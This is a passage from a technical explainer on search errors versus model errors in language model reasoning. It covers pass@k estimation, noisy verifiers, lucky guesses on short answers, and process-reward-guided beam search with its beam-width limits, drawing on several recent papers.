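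Welleck and colleagues conclude that perfect search would not resolve the 91.6% and the 65.2%. That doesn't follow from their own definition, because another correct solution might have scored higher than the known one. The network often wrote integrals in roundabout ways. Asked to integrate −136, it produced x² − x(x + 130) + 2x, which is wrong because it simplifies to −128x. With 138 in place of 130, the expression would have been correct but looked very different from the obvious solution, −136x.

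Welleck and colleagues found stronger evidence in a second experiment, where they widened the beam to 500 on simple exponential functions. When none of the 500 candidates was correct, the top one had an average probability of 0.94, and all 500 together had 0.994. In a typical case, all the answers outside the list shared the remaining 0.006, so none could outscore the top candidate. This proves a model error without a list of all the correct solutions. More generally, any output with a probability above 0.5 must be the mode, so if a checker rejects it, the error is a model error rather than a search error.

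The top candidate was wrong for roughly 30% of these problems, but all 500 candidates were wrong for only about 3%. Checking more candidates helped less on harder problems. For sums of three powers of x, the failure rate fell only from 99.5% with one candidate to 91.3% with 50. For one set of 3,000 problems, checking took about five minutes with one candidate per problem and more than two hours with 50.

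### Pass@k, the counterpart of Oracle WER

Language models usually produce several answers by sampling, not by beam search. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct, averaged over the problems. If a model answers a problem correctly with probability p, then for that problem:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

In practice p is unknown, so researchers draw n samples, count the c correct ones, and calculate how often a random choice of k of them would include a correct one. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, give the formula, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a:

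pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

If two of ten samples are correct, 56 of the 120 ways to choose three contain no correct answer. Pass@3 is therefore 1 − 56/120, or about 53%.

*Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) points out that pass@k equals the accuracy of a system that picks among k samples with a perfect checker. Pass@k therefore plays the same role as Oracle WER, and the gap between pass@k and the accuracy of the answers actually chosen corresponds to the oracle gap. Neither gap separates search errors from model errors.

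The way an answer is chosen from many samples can make a large difference to accuracy. In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, Hou (2026) drew 32 answers to each of 512 school mathematics questions from a model with one billion parameters. A single sample was right 20.9% of the time, and the most common answer was right 45.5% of the time. A perfect checker, which picks a correct answer whenever one of the 32 is correct, reached the pass@32 ceiling of 77.2%.

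Hou then reversed some of the checker's verdicts at random. Accuracy fell to 53.1% with 10% reversed and to 28.7% with 30% reversed. A small error rate lowers accuracy this much because wrong answers often far outnumber right ones. If 2 of 32 answers are right, a checker that errs 10% of the time approves, on average, 1.8 of the right answers and 3 of the 30 wrong ones. A random choice among the approved answers is then right only a little more than a third of the time.

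More samples may not help if the selector can't pick out the correct one. Yue and Qu (2026), in *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry*, tested a seven-billion-parameter model on 441 hard geometry problems. Their main selector used a second model to rate each sample, then added up the ratings of samples that gave the same numerical answer. Going from 8 samples to 16 raised pass@k from 60.3% to 68.9%, but the accuracy of the chosen answers rose only from 37.9% to 38.0%.

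The new right answers tended to be rare in their lists. The next table shows how often two selectors found the right answer, depending on how many of the 16 samples contained it.

| Samples with the right answer | Single highest-rated sample | Highest total rating |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.8% | 4.9% |
| 2 | 26.6% | 13.5% |
| 3 or more | 67.7% | 75.6% |

Adding up ratings helps when several samples agree on the right answer, but it works against a right answer that occurs only once or twice. The better selector therefore depends on how often the generator gets a problem right.

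### Lucky guesses

At large k, pass@k can also reflect luck, because a random guess is much more likely to match a short numerical answer than a whole transcript. If there are 30 possible answers, 100 random guesses include the right one 97% of the time.

In *Beyond Pass@k*, Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025) found this effect in a set of probability problems with only 30 different answers. Their base model, which had no further training on such problems, reached a pass@k of 100% with 8,192 samples. *INFUSER* (2026), a paper on training models to reason, excludes pure multiple-choice tests from its pass@k comparison for this reason.

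Dragoi and colleagues propose reporting the share of problems that a model gets right at least a given fraction of the time. Suppose one model solves every problem half the time, and another always solves half the problems and never solves the rest. Both have a pass@1 of 50%. The first has a pass@10 of 99.9%, while the second stays at 50% despite being more dependable on the problems it can solve. On five mathematics tasks that differed from the training problems, the base model got 14.9% of problems right at least a fifth of the time, but only 1.1% at least four fifths of the time. The best of five further-trained versions got 33.6% and 23.3% at the same thresholds.

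A model may also reach a right answer through faulty reasoning. Wen and colleagues compared a base model with a version trained by reinforcement learning that rewards correct final answers. With enough samples, the base model caught up on pass@k. But when the reasoning also had to be correct, it stayed behind on two sets of competition problems at every k up to 1,024. Another language model judged the reasoning, and because it can make mistakes, the researchers had it check each solution several times.

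Yue and Qu also had a language model judge 195 derivations that ended in the right number, and it accepted only 12. Human reviewers agreed with all 20 verdicts they checked, but about 12% of the rejections involved facts that the written description of the figure did not specify, so the judge may have been too strict. Pass@k therefore indicates how many right final answers a selector could find, but it is a much less reliable measure of how many problems the model can solve by sound reasoning.

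### Search guided by a separate scorer

A system can rate partial answers and continue only the best, instead of waiting for complete ones. The search usually advances by one reasoning step at a time, such as a paragraph, rather than one token. A language model, the generator, proposes several next steps, and a second model, the guide, rates them. A common guide is a process reward model (PRM), which estimates whether each step is correct.

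Such a system has two scores, so anyone reporting a search error has to say which score they mean. Suppose a wrong answer has a log-probability of −15 under the generator and a rating of 0.8 from the guide, while the right answer has −12 and 0.7. If the system returns the wrong answer, it has made a search error under the generator's score. Under the guide's score, this comparison shows no search error, but it shows a model error, because the guide rated a wrong answer above the right one.

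Yu, Li and Wang (2025) traced failures of this kind in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*. Their guide estimated the chance that a partial solution would lead to a correct answer, and the search kept 8 of 64 candidates at each step. They counted a partial solution as valid if at least one of several random completions reached the correct answer. In 77–89% of failed searches, depending on the model and test set, the generator had produced valid partial solutions at some step and the search had pruned them all. In the rest, the generator had produced no valid candidate at some step.

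When the search prunes every valid candidate because the guide rated them too low, the guide is at fault, even though the failure looks like a search error. A better guide would fix the cause, while keeping more candidates would make the guide's mistakes less harmful.

Yu and colleagues also found that guided search lost its advantage as the number of answers grew. On the hardest of five levels of competition problems, it beat plain sampling by 7.0 percentage points with one complete answer but trailed by 23.9 points with 32. They counted a problem as solved if any answer was right. Varied answers score better on that measure, so the disadvantage may be smaller for a system that has to return a single answer.

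*Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) constructs a case where beam search does much worse than a suitable sampling method, even though the guide's estimates contain no error. The beam discards every answer that starts with a certain token, and avoiding this would require a beam width that grows exponentially with the answer's length.

### Overestimation in wide beams

Dalal and colleagues derive their limit on useful beam width from a simple model in which each candidate's score is its true quality plus random noise. One of n candidates is right, and its quality exceeds that of the wrong ones by Δ. The noise is independent for each candidate and normally distributed with standard deviation σ.

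The right candidate gets only one draw of noise, which is zero on average. The wrong candidates get n − 1 draws, and the best of them has an expected advantage from luck of roughly σ√(2 ln(n − 1)). The right candidate is expected to stay ahead only if:

Δ > σ√(2 ln(n − 1))

Solving for n gives the largest pool that meets the condition:

n = 1 + exp(Δ² / 2σ²)

In the experiments, a beam of width k extends each of its k partial answers in k ways, giving k² candidates. The largest useful width is therefore the square root of n, rounded down.

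| Quality gap Δ | Largest pool | Largest beam width |
|---|---|---|
| 1 × σ | 2 | 1 |
| 2 × σ | 8 | 2 |
| 3 × σ | 91 | 9 |

Reducing the noise therefore does far more for the useful width than a proportional increase in computing time.

To test this, Dalal and colleagues ran the same search on questions from ten subjects, guided either by the generator's own average log-probability per token or by a PRM trained on mathematics. The figures are the percentages of questions answered correctly.

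| Generator | Own score, width 1 | Own score, width 4 | PRM, width 1 | PRM, width 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 71.3 | 71.4 | 71.7 | 75.1 |
| Llama | 59.7 | 54.3 | 59.2 | 65.4 |
| Mistral | 42.4 | 38.5 | 42.3 | 51.2 |

A wider beam did not help Qwen and seemed to hurt the other two models when the generator's own score guided the search, but it helped all three when the PRM guided the search. The losses are uncertain, since the standard error for Llama at width 4 was 3.4 points, but the difference between the two guides is clear.

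In one biology question, the search dropped a path to the right answer, which scored −3.0496, because a path to a wrong answer scored −3.0405. Across 2,770 such choices in biology, the top two candidates' scores differed by less than 0.1 in 44% of cases. Dalal and colleagues suggest checking for small margins in a trial run, or comparing search widths 1 and 2, before running a wide search.

The experiments support the advice to improve the guide first, but the formula doesn't fully explain the losses. If one of ten candidates is right, a random pick succeeds 10% of the time. If the noise is independent, picking the highest-scoring candidate does better than that whenever the right candidate scores higher on average. Large noise can make selection nearly useless, but not worse than a random pick from the same pool. The formula also assumes that a larger pool adds only wrong candidates. If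 it adds right ones in proportion, noise raises some of their scores too. If the losses for Llama and Mistral are real, the models' own scores probably favoured certain wrong answers consistently, which is a bias and not just noise.

Widening the beam also has a benefit that the formula ignores, as Dalal and colleagues acknowledge. A beam of width 4 generates 16 candidates and keeps four, so it loses the right path only if at least four wrong ones outscore it. Joo and Klabjan (2026) reach the same conclusion in *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide*. The more partial answers a search keeps, the more of the guide's errors have to coincide before it loses every good one. The number of candidates generated and the number kept are separate settings, and raising only the first gives wrong candidates more chances to score well by luck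 but doesn't add this protection.

Joo and Klabjan's own method keeps partial answers that combine high ratings with variety, so the whole beam is less likely to reflect one error in the guide's ratings. It improved PRM-guided search by 17–35% on average without retraining either model, and it beat the other methods in 14 of 16 settings. In Yu and colleagues' tests of the first step, keeping more candidates narrowed the gap between the guide and a perfect selector, but a significant gap remained even with 16 candidates.
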